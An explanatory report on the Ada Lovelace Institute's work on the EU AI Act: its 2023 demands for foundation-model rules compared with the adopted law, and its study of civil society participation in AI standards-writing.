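# The Ada Lovelace Institute's work on the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models

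## What is the Ada Lovelace Institute, and what rules was the EU writing for foundation models?

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research institute, with offices in London and Brussels, that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. In 2023 it advised European Union lawmakers on the contested rules for foundation models in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Developers train foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on broad data, and others can adapt them to many uses. The institute has also studied who writes the technical standards behind the Act, and it later commented on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers of these models can follow to show that they comply.

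The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. The institute's *Our funders* page lists eight founding partners. Four are learned societies or research institutes: the British Academy, the Royal Society, the Royal Statistical Society and the Alan Turing Institute. The others are the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, two charitable funders (Luminate and the Wellcome Trust), and techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry. The foundation's first grant was £5 million over five years, according to ITPro's *Ada Lovelace Institute appoints first board members*, and it remains the main funder. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation have also funded the institute. The institute says its partners and funders support its independence from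 government, universities and the private sector.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's stated mission is to make data and AI "work for people and society", which its *About* page explains largely in terms of distributing benefits and power fairly. In 2023 Connor Dunlop, its European Public Policy Lead, ran its work on the AI Act from Brussels. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*, he called the weeks around the final negotiation "all consuming". The fund supports civil society groups that work on AI policy and lists the institute among its grantees, so the institute took part in the debate as well as studying it. The institute's first contributions on the Act, in March 2022, were *Regulating AI in Europe*, an expert opinion it commissioned from the law professor Lilian Edwards, and a policy briefing with 18 recommendations for strengthening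 the proposal.

### A law built around uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product-safety law. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, and that remains the core of the Act. The Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest covers banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The next covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market, must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they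 are talking to a machine, and the Act leaves the rest alone.

This works as long as the provider knows what the product is for. But suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it. One customer builds a recipe assistant on the model, and another builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 design, the second customer is the provider of a high-risk system and has all the duties, while the model's developer has none because it named no purpose. Yet that customer, called a "downstream provider" in the debate, did not choose the training data and may never see it. If the model has learned a bias against older applicants, the customer can do little more than test for it and perhaps reduce its effects.

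Moving the duties up to the developer creates a different problem, because the developer cannot foresee every use or test for each one. The dispute was about where along this chain the law should apply. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, describes the two sides with a comparison from telecoms. Some people wanted to regulate only the finished products on the market, while others wanted to regulate the entire production chain, with the foundation model as a kind of wholesale component.

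### From the 2021 proposal to the December 2023 deal

The Commission's proposal had no provisions on foundation models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how the Council, which represents the national governments and changes presidency every six months, added them. Slovenia's draft, in 2021, left general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for an application that the law covered. Under France, in the first half of 2022, the Council instead attached some obligations to general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet all the high-risk obligations.

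The Council's December 2022 position was softer than this suggests. The Commission would first have had to decide, in a separate legal act, how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI. Article 4c of the Council's text also exempted any provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its system's instructions. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. It is hard to say how many providers this condition would have stopped from claiming the exemption, since nobody ever had to apply it. Without it, a developer could have avoided the requirements by writing a disclaimer, leaving the downstream provider to meet them.

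OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week before the Council settled its position. By the time the European Parliament settled its own, in June 2023, foundation models were a public issue, and the Parliament wrote an article specifically for them. The law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023) set out the committee version of this Article 28b. Its definition covered a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The provider of any such model, whatever its eventual use, would have had to:

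- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and demonstrate this through design, testing and analysis;
- examine its data sources for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and meet sustainability standards;
- write technical documentation and instructions that downstream providers could use;
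- register the model in an EU database before release.

Providers of models for generative AI would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The Parliament proposed regulating the model itself, whereas the Council had let developers avoid the high-risk rules by disclaiming high-risk uses.

The two institutions then had to reconcile their texts in trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree the final wording of a law. By the session of 24 October 2023, they seemed close to a tiered scheme with stricter duties only for the most powerful models. The Parliament had given up the idea of one set of rules for every foundation model. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. Under it, all providers would document what their models could and could not do and show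 that they respected copyright. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them, assess their systemic risks and face audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law entering into force, while the Parliament thought the decision important enough to belong in the Act.

Kohn and van Neerven write that four days later, at a technical meeting on 9 November, government representatives opposed any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's side reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, it called for "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, with the results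 of bias studies and the intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Sanctions would come only after repeated breaches of the code.

The paper's principle was that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", so the law should regulate systems and their uses. That was a fair reading of the Act's original design, so critics of the tiers called them a "regulation within regulation". The principle is weakest where a defect enters during training. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is responsible for how the tool is used, but it cannot change the data the model was trained on. The company could have learned more about the model from data sheets, but these would not have obliged the developer to fix anything.

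The other reason for the U-turn, according to Kohn and van Neerven, was pressure from national AI companies, above all Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had recently secured funding commitments of $500 million, and the French start-up Mistral. Both feared that regulation would hold them back as they tried to catch up with American and Chinese competitors. This objection had some force against the Parliament's Article 28b, which covered every foundation model, but less against the October scheme, whose stricter tier would have applied mainly to the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. Under that scheme, a European company would have faced the basic duties from the start and the stricter ones only once it had caught up, though a company that plans to catch up has reason to care about the stricter duties too.

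On 19 November, the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and made computing power the first measure of systemic risk. Providers could use non-binding codes of practice as a guide to compliance, and the text did not mention sanctions. Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the Act through the Parliament, had already said that leaving the matter to later acts was "not the desired scenario".

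The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. It kept binding duties and two tiers, and restored fines, which the November compromise had left out. Some governments remained unhappy and, Genna recounts, discussed reopening the negotiation. This was a real threat because four member states can be enough to block a decision in the Council. The governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, the Parliament followed on 13 March, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

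### The rules as adopted

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026, describes a law that regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models by their capabilities. The rules for GPAI models were added during the negotiation. The Act defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before their release on the market.

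Article 53 requires GPAI providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and to give downstream providers the information they need to build on the model. Providers must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Genna calls these "mere transparency obligations" and doubts that they would hold anyone back. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

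Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties are the final law's closest equivalent to the Parliament's Article 28b, but they apply to far fewer models.

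The rules on systemic risk apply to models that meet a definition Genna finds nearly circular. A systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, with effects large enough to spread across the market or society. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 avoids this circularity by setting a threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations by a computer). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token of text (a word or part of one), so a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a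 model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Genna worries that this gives the Commission enough discretion to conduct industrial policy.

The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

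The EU has since amended the Act once, but barely changed these rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its best-known effect is to postpone the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also widens the AI Office's powers over AI systems built on a model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. In the chapter on GPAI models, it changes only Article 56(6). The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, and must instead publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

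The threshold of 10^25 remains in the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Because the threshold is fixed while "the most advanced models" keep becoming more capable, the presumption will over time cover models well behind the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Article 51 lets the Commission update the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects, but as of that report the Commission had not committed to doing so.

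## What did the institute ask for in the 2023 negotiations, and how much of it became law?

In February 2023, before the Parliament had settled its position, *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023), published on the institute's blog, compared two ways of releasing foundation models and how much control each leaves the developer. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell remote access through an application programming interface (API), which passes customers' inputs to the model and returns its outputs, or it can release the model as open source by publishing its parameters for anyone to download. OpenAI chose an API for its image generator DALL-E, while Stability AI and RunwayML published a very similar model, Stable Diffusion. OpenAI could watch for misuse, cut off a customer and correct the model for everyone at once, but the publishers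 of Stable Diffusion could do none of this to copies that others had already downloaded. People who downloaded the model could examine and change its parameters, which API customers often cannot do.

Küspert and colleagues favoured neither API release, which concentrates control in the most powerful companies, nor open release, which without guardrails had already led to racist and sexist outputs and to lawsuits over copyrighted images. They concluded that the law should set the same requirements for design, quality and reliability however a developer releases a model, and vary only how it enforces them. They wrote in a personal capacity, but the institute took the same position that autumn.

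The Ada Lovelace Institute set out its full negotiating position in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing for the trilogues. The briefing's case for regulating models starts from the point that an error in a model can spread quickly to the applications built on it. The evidence for this is slight, consisting of a remark by Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, that products tuned to one version of an OpenAI model could suddenly break when OpenAI changed it. The remark shows how much customers depend on the developer, but not that flaws spread. Downstream companies can also sometimes filter out bad outputs or train the model not to produce them.

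Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, made a better argument two days after the deal, which was that it is better to fix an error once at the source than a thousand times in deployment. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the institute, wrote that some small companies lack the power or access to fix such errors at all. This reasoning works best for flaws that a model has whatever its use. Hendrix (2023), in *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations*, reported that Dunlop conceded that part of the risk comes from where a company deploys the model.

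### Checks before a model goes on sale

The institute wanted the EU to adopt the Parliament's Article 28b in full and add to it. One addition would have required developers to notify the AI Office or a national regulator when they started a large training run, and to disclose the computing power involved and the results of capability evaluations. Regulators and vetted researchers would also have had early access to the model. The institute took the idea from a June 2023 proposal by Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone, and its purpose was to narrow the gap between what developers know and what regulators know. The institute did not say how large a training run would have to be. Developers would also have had to report at least twice, because a model's capabilities can't be evaluated when training starts.

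The institute's most demanding addition was third-party conformity assessment. Under the Act, most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. The institute wanted foundation models to go through the stricter procedure of Annex VII, in which a notified body (an organisation that a national authority has approved) examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Auditors would have full access to the API and the data. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe and compliant before distributing it widely.

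The institute modelled its proposal on American medical regulation. The maker of a Class III medical device, such as a pacemaker, agrees a testing protocol with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and must convince the agency that the device is safe and effective before selling it. The institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, concludes that foundation models are at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous.

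A pacemaker, however, has one purpose, and a trial can test how well it serves it. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that the FDA mostly judges devices in narrow contexts, so its methods may miss systemic risks and unexpected capabilities. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group that also wanted duties on foundation models, argued that FDA-style approval best suits finished applications and may be unworkable for the models underneath. To address this problem, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a second approval gate for applications in critical areas. But even the first gate needs agreed tests, and Dunlop told Hendrix that the lack of adequate evaluations was a clear gap. Without such evaluations, an Annex VII check would mostly have certified a company's procedures and paperwork.

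The institute also argued that self-assessments and audits by hired contractors have consistently been worse than accredited third-party or government audits. The two works it cites study other industries. One of them, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) by Victor Bennett and colleagues, found that garages licensed to test vehicle emissions passed more cars when they had to compete for customers. The institute's own proposal could have the same problem, because under EU product law manufacturers usually choose and pay the notified body that assesses their products. American medical device makers, by contrast, cannot choose a more lenient regulator than the FDA.

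There were also few people qualified to do the checking. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that a pool of AI auditors would take time to build, but said that other sectors had built one and named four auditing organisations that already existed. It pointed to civil aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But the institute itself linked that fall to the monitoring of incidents, so the example supports reporting accidents but gives little reason to expect enough auditors. If models must be checked before sale, a shortage of auditors prevents European companies from using the models still waiting for one.

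European developers objected to the cost of much milder rules than these. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with Aleph Alpha and two other companies, warned that the Spanish presidency's tiers would raise operating costs and slow companies' entry to the market. The institute replied that duties on developers spare the smaller companies downstream, and it could cite support from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents such companies. This reply addresses the concerns of a European model developer's customers but does little to answer the developer's objection about its own costs.

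The briefing does not estimate the cost of compliance. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre for research on foundation models, judged that disclosure duties would cost developers little, but it could not confidently price a stricter tier with outside audits. Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, that put compliance at roughly 1% of development costs for models one step below the most advanced. Neither source priced the institute's scheme. By December, the Ada Lovelace Institute had conceded in *Safe before sale* that a high cost could reduce the number of developers and benefit the established ones, and it suggested lighter requirements for small companies with few users.

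After the assessment, the developer would release the model in stages through "structured access", admitting a limited number of users at first and restricting how they could use, modify or copy it. If serious problems appeared, the developer would delay or cancel the full release. The institute contrasted this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users while still in beta testing. The argument is strongest for open-source models, since nobody can recall parameters once they are public. The institute did not specify how long the trial period would last, or what would end it beyond regulators having "more visibility". A small trial would also miss harms that depend on mass use, such as machine-written misinformation produced in large volumes.

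### Open source and the largest models

Staged release meant that nobody could publish a new foundation model straight away, and the institute opposed any blanket exemption for open source. The AI Office could instead exempt particular models that served the public, such as those of a volunteer collective. The institute reasoned that open release is often a business strategy, as when Google used open-source Android to control a platform. Dunlop gave Hendrix the example of Llama 2, which Meta had published with "massive commercial interest" in doing so.

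Some groups that wanted binding rules disagreed about this one. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) argues that independent open-source developers could not meet the Parliament's duties because they often lack the resources and organisation. In July, Open Future had joined GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others in proposing basic duties for every model and heavier ones only for models that better-resourced organisations deploy at scale. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* similarly objected to a "one size fits all" regime. The European AI Forum wanted to reward openness by placing few other duties on developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a user guide. Closed models would undergo outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

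The institute replied that an exemption would push the burden onto the small company that adapts the open model and sells the result. This is a fair point, and it explains why the institute saw no conflict between strict rules and small business. But exemptions on application would still have left a volunteer project under the full rules until officials decided its case. The institute would also have exempted models according to the developer's motive, which doesn't fit its safety argument that nobody can withdraw a published model. That is as true of a charity's model as of Meta's. Hacker took the safety argument further and recommended banning open release even for models trained with about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

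The institute was tentatively open to extra duties for the most significant models. It listed possible measures for identifying them, including computing power, training costs, the number of business customers and a figure of 45 million users, but preferred to leave the choice to the AI Office or to later legislation. It wanted any threshold reviewed every 12 months. The European AI Forum objected that computing power does not correlate with capability and that any fixed number would need constant updating. The first claim is too strong, since developers have generally made models more capable by adding computing power. The second has held up better, because by April 2026 experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the threshold.

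The institute also wanted the Council's Article 4c removed from the Act. It called the article a loophole but did not mention its good-faith condition.

### Inspection after release, and who would pay

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted several ways to find faults after a model went on sale. Developers can game a check made before sale, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests, and a model can behave differently once a hospital or school builds it into another system. The institute wanted developers that sell API access to run a complaint mechanism for users, correct what they could and inform the regulator, since they still control the model. It also wanted products to carry the name of the model they use, so that people could trace a fault to its source.

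The institute asked that vetted researchers be allowed to test models for weaknesses, much as the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. Outsiders look for different things than a company's own testers and have less reason to overlook problems. The researchers would need legal protection, or a "safe harbour", because an honest test can breach a company's terms of service. The institute did not say who would vet the researchers.

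A European benchmarking institute would bring together national measurement bodies to develop tests and thresholds for safe models. This proposal most directly addressed the complaint that auditors had nothing to measure against, though a new body could hardly have produced the tests in time for the first audits.

The institute supported the Parliament's proposal for an AI Office, which would coordinate cross-border cases and carry out inspections. It wanted the office to have funding on the scale of nuclear or aviation safety, partly from a levy on developers above some threshold of computing power or training costs. It noted that the European Medicines Agency gets 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates, and that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. A regulator that depends on fees may become reluctant to upset the companies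 that pay them. A compulsory levy reduces that risk because companies cannot withhold it, but the regulator's income would still grow with the industry.

Beyond foundation models, the institute opposed new filters that would let providers argue that their systems were not high-risk. It supported fundamental rights impact assessments before deployment, and rights for affected people to complain, go to court and receive an explanation of a decision.

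### How the demands compare with the law

The table compares these demands with the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| Demand | Act as adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 28b duties for every foundation model | Documentation and copyright duties for all (Article 53); risk duties only for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Partly |
| Notice of large training runs | Notice within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it (Article 52) | Partly |
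| Third-party assessment before sale | Providers evaluate their own models (Article 55); the Commission may evaluate them too (Article 92) | Not adopted |
| Staged release | No such duty; the Commission may request a restriction or recall (Article 93) | Not adopted |
| Complaint mechanism run by the developer | None; downstream providers may complain to the AI Office (Article 89) | Not adopted |
| No blanket open-source exemption | Exemption from documentation duties only, and not for models with systemic risk (Article 53) | Partly |
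| Extra duties for the most significant models | Articles 51 and 55 | Adopted |
| No Article 4c disclaimer | Absent from the rules on models | Adopted |
| Vetted researcher access and safe harbour | Neither; the Commission may appoint independent experts (Article 92) | Not adopted |
| Benchmarking institute | None; the Commission is to encourage benchmarks (Article 15) | Not adopted |
| Central AI Office | Article 64 | Adopted |
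| Levy on developers | None | Not adopted |
| No filter on high-risk status | Filter included (Article 6) | Not adopted |
| Rights impact assessments | Mainly for public services, credit scoring and some insurance (Article 27) | Partly |
| Redress | Rights to complain and to an explanation (Articles 85 and 86); no new right to go to court | Partly |

The institute wanted extra duties for the largest models on top of Article 28b, but in the final deal the negotiators also used the tiers to remove most of Article 28b for everyone else. On open source, the law came closer to the institute's position than the table suggests, because recital 103 denies the exemption to developers that charge for a component or make money from it in other ways. A small part of Article 4c survives in Article 25, under which a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its AI system need not give its documentation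 to a company that uses the system that way anyway. The developer of a model must still meet the duties in Article 53.

The Parliament already supported most of what passed, so the overlap between the institute's demands and the law is weak evidence that the institute influenced the outcome. Many others wanted the same things. Stanford CRFM's survey of positions a week before the deal lists the institute with the AI Now Institute, Open Future, the Future of Life Institute and Europe's creative industries as supporters of duties on foundation models. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk* describes an earlier brief in which 57 signatories asked the EU not to exempt the original developers.

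The institute's influence is easier to judge from its proposals that went beyond the Parliament's. Of these, only the extra duties for the largest models and a narrow form of notice became law, and both had other backers. Open Future credits its own July paper with key elements of the Spanish compromise on tiers, and Mulani and Whittlestone proposed the notice requirement before the institute did. AlgorithmWatch, another campaign group, credited civil society as a whole with winning the impact assessments, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*. Such claims come from interested parties and do not single out the institute. Stanford's survey is more independent, but it shows only that the institute was a visible participant.

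### Accepting the compromise

Other critics soon listed what the December deal lacked. The European AI & Society Fund reported that Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had pointed out that most general-purpose models would face no third-party assessment, and Hacker regretted the absence of researcher access. On 30 January 2024, three days before the governments' ambassadors voted on the text, the institute published a statement in which Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, called the Act a "workable, pragmatic compromise" and urged the governments and the Parliament to approve it. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) warned that blocking the Act or delaying it until 2025 would take the EU "back to square one" and let the biggest AI companies speed up without safeguards.

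The statement refers to "legitimate concerns around some aspects of the Act" but names none of them. This may be because some governments were discussing whether to reopen the negotiation, and a list of faults could have helped those who wanted weaker rules. The promise that European businesses would benefit from "proper assurance of the underlying technology" is harder to defend, because the Act left developers to evaluate their own models.

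By then, the institute had dropped its requests for this law to include independent assessment before sale, staged release, researcher access, the benchmarking institute and the levy, and had accepted a high-risk filter that it opposed. It still wanted outside checks on foundation models. *Safe before sale*, which it had published the month before, called for regulators to approve these models before release. In an interview with the European AI & Society Fund after the deal, Dunlop was still asking for an AI Office with the expertise for third-party evaluations and as much funding as a nuclear or aviation regulator.

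## Why did the institute study who writes AI standards, and what did it find?

Before the trilogues began, the institute had also studied the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act states the duties for these systems in general terms and leaves most of the detail to technical standards, which a private committee writes. In the institute's discussion paper *Inclusive AI governance* (March 2023), lead author Christine Galvagna and three colleagues asked whether such a committee can decide how far the law protects people's rights, and whether civil society groups, such as trade unions and consumer organisations, could help it. The paper does not cover general-purpose AI models, whose providers can use the Code of Practice until standards for those models exist.

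### How EU law uses standards

The EU has regulated many products through standards since 1985, because writing technical specifications into legislation was too slow. The law contains only "essential requirements", which state the result a product must achieve but not how to achieve it. The Commission asks a European standards body to write standards for those requirements. These bodies are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). For the AI Act, the work went to JTC 21, a joint committee that two of the European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021.

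When the committee finishes a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider following this "harmonised standard" complies with the requirements it covers. A provider may choose another method but must show that it works. Most companies therefore have good reason to follow the standard, which gives its writers a large say in what the law means in practice.

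The EU tries to limit their power by keeping political choices in the legislation. Its directive on recreational boats, for instance, sets maximum noise levels, from 67 decibels for engines of up to 10 kilowatts to 75 for those above 40. Lawmakers have set the limits, so the engineers only have to work out how to measure the noise. The draft AI Act instead required high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and any remaining risk to be "acceptable", and both phrases are still in the Act. A committee can standardise how to measure the error rate of a facial recognition system, but the Act does not specify whether one false match in a thousand is appropriate when the police use it. Galvagna calls this a "regulatory gap".

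The AI Act differs less from older product law than the boat example suggests. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires only that a device's risks be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. But there is no agreed unit for measuring a loss of privacy, whereas doctors can count injuries and deaths.

Galvagna considered whether other guidance could fill the gap. The draft Act required providers to take account of the "state of the art", but good engineering practice does not determine how much risk to a right is acceptable. The Commission could also send consultants to check draft standards against the law. Their recruitment notices typically listed industrial experience or a master's degree as requirements, but not knowledge of human rights law.

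### What the interviews and workshop found

Galvagna interviewed seven people in spring 2022. Five took part in JTC 21:

- James Davenport, a computer scientist at the University of Bath;
- Ansgar Koene of the consultancy Ernst & Young;
- Adam Leon Smith of the technology company Dragonfly;
- David Filip of Huawei's research centre in Ireland;
- Philippe Saint-Aubin, on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

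The other two were Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, and Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress. In June 2022 the project also held an online workshop at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Twenty-five people attended, but fewer than half answered the polls.

This evidence is thin, and Galvagna describes the paper's conclusions as tentative. JTC 21 does not publish its members' names, and most of the experts Galvagna could identify declined to talk. Three of the seven interviewees represented the same national body, BSI. The committee had also barely started work, so the interviewees had little experience of it to report.

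Galvagna had a stake in the subject too. She belonged to an ETUC task force on AI, and in 2021 she had applied unsuccessfully with a student-led non-profit to take part in European standards work. The paper discloses both in its notes. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab funded the project, but the findings hardly favour large technology companies.

The rules on who may take part keep out most civil society groups. A group can apply to join JTC 21 as a "liaison organisation" if it has member organisations in at least four countries, and fewer than a quarter of those who answered the workshop poll said their organisation met this condition. The EU also funds four organisations, one each for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, and standards bodies must involve them. To qualify for this role, a group needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of the member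 states, which no group at the workshop had. No funded organisation represents privacy, fair elections or education, although the Act's high-risk rules affect all three.

Participation also requires somebody who can attend without a break for years. Saint-Aubin estimated that each standard takes two to ten hours a month. Standards take two to five years, with AI near the upper end, so the total is roughly 50 to 600 hours. By this estimate, one full-time employee could follow more than a dozen standards, which makes the hours a smaller obstacle than the need for continuous attendance. Representatives who miss meetings lose track of the discussion and lose influence, and in some national bodies they lose their good standing. None of the groups in the poll was certain that it could commit the time.

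The groups that do take part may change very little. ETUC commented on a 60-page standard and found its suggestions in a single footnote. ANEC contributed to another standard for six years and got one line changed. Galvagna presents these results as a sign that industry dominates, but Filip told her that even industry experts are "lucky" to get one to three lines into a final text.

Giovannini gave better evidence of a conflict between commercial and public interests. When an international committee set maximum surface temperatures for household appliances, ANEC presented evidence from burns hospitals that the existing norms were unsafe. Industry representatives kept those norms anyway, and Giovannini believes they wanted to avoid the cost of safer materials. In another case, a group drawn mainly from five dominant lift manufacturers chose a colour contrast for button panels that was too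 low for visually impaired people. The Commission refused to cite that standard, which shows that its final check can catch some bad decisions. Neither case involved AI, and Galvagna found no sign of this problem in JTC 21.

### Why more participation would not close the gap

The interviews give a reason to doubt that civil society could supply the missing answers. Koene said that JTC 21's experts "dance around" phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they "do not have the right" to define them. Filip said that a committee can work out how to reduce deaths from machinery, but not how much intrusion into workers' privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury. The experts therefore preferred to write procedures, which specify what steps a provider should take and what it should document but set no threshold.

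Davenport's example of hiring software shows what this leaves open. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for a job and the software must shortlist ten. If it picks equal numbers of each, one in four women and one in sixteen men are shortlisted. If the shortlist reflects the applicant pool, it has eight men and two women, which is one in ten of each group. Software trained on the company's past decisions might choose ten men and still be "accurate" in predicting whom the company would have hired.

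Davenport pointed out that neither British nor EU law specifies which pattern is right. Discrimination is illegal, but courts usually judge particular cases after the event, while a programmer needs a rule beforehand.

An equality organisation on the committee could explain who loses under each rule, but it would have no more authority than Davenport to choose one. Davenport thought that having civil society groups interpret these provisions would not help. Their presence could do harm if it made a private committee's political choice look more legitimate than it was.

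The expected benefits of including them are more modest. In a separate group on algorithmic bias that Koene chaired, people without a computing background proposed an annex on how norms differ between cultures. Giovannini argued that even a standard on record-keeping can affect a person's right to a remedy, and that consumer or rights groups are well placed to notice this. Several such groups together might also resist an unsafe industry norm more successfully than ANEC could alone.

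Galvagna therefore made two sets of proposals. To widen participation, she suggested that the EU fund organisations representing more interests, and that the Commission's StandICT grants, which pay individual experts to work on standards, cover more kinds of rights expertise. She also proposed a civil society hub that would train newcomers and keep staff in the meetings for groups that could contribute only occasionally. The hub fits the evidence best because it meets the need for continuous attendance. Funding alone would not be enough, since Saint-Aubin said unions also lack people willing to do the work.

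She proposed settling the political questions through common specifications, which the Commission writes itself and which have the same legal effect as harmonised standards. She also suggested a benchmarking institute, which the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for again in the trilogues. Common specifications would give the decision to a body with more political authority, though the national officials who vote on them usually come from trade and economy ministries. They would not solve the measurement problem. Filip objected that an AI system can affect several rights at once, so no single scale captures the risk. A benchmarking institute might develop better measures, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold, which lawmakers had avoided doing.

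### Common specifications and the Commission's checks

The final Act gave the Commission less freedom to write common specifications than the draft did. Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission could write them whenever it considered the standards insufficient or saw a need to address specific concerns about safety or rights. Article 41, as adopted in 2024, allows this only if the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable harmonised standard in the Official Journal, and none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission must also consult an advisory forum that includes civil society, which partly provides the wider consultation that Galvagna wanted.

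The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications. It might issue guidance where standards were late, and would reconsider if the finished ones proved inadequate. Under its checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements but be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard for Davenport's shortlist could hardly meet both criteria. The reply supports Galvagna's diagnosis, because the Commission does not want the committee to interpret the law and has not set the thresholds itself.

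In its reply, the Commission also said it had rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, partly because the standard's concept of risk was too different from the Act's. Galvagna had expected international standards to be of little help. The Commission also said it had decided to have its own staff review the AI standards, instead of the consultants whose expertise she doubted.

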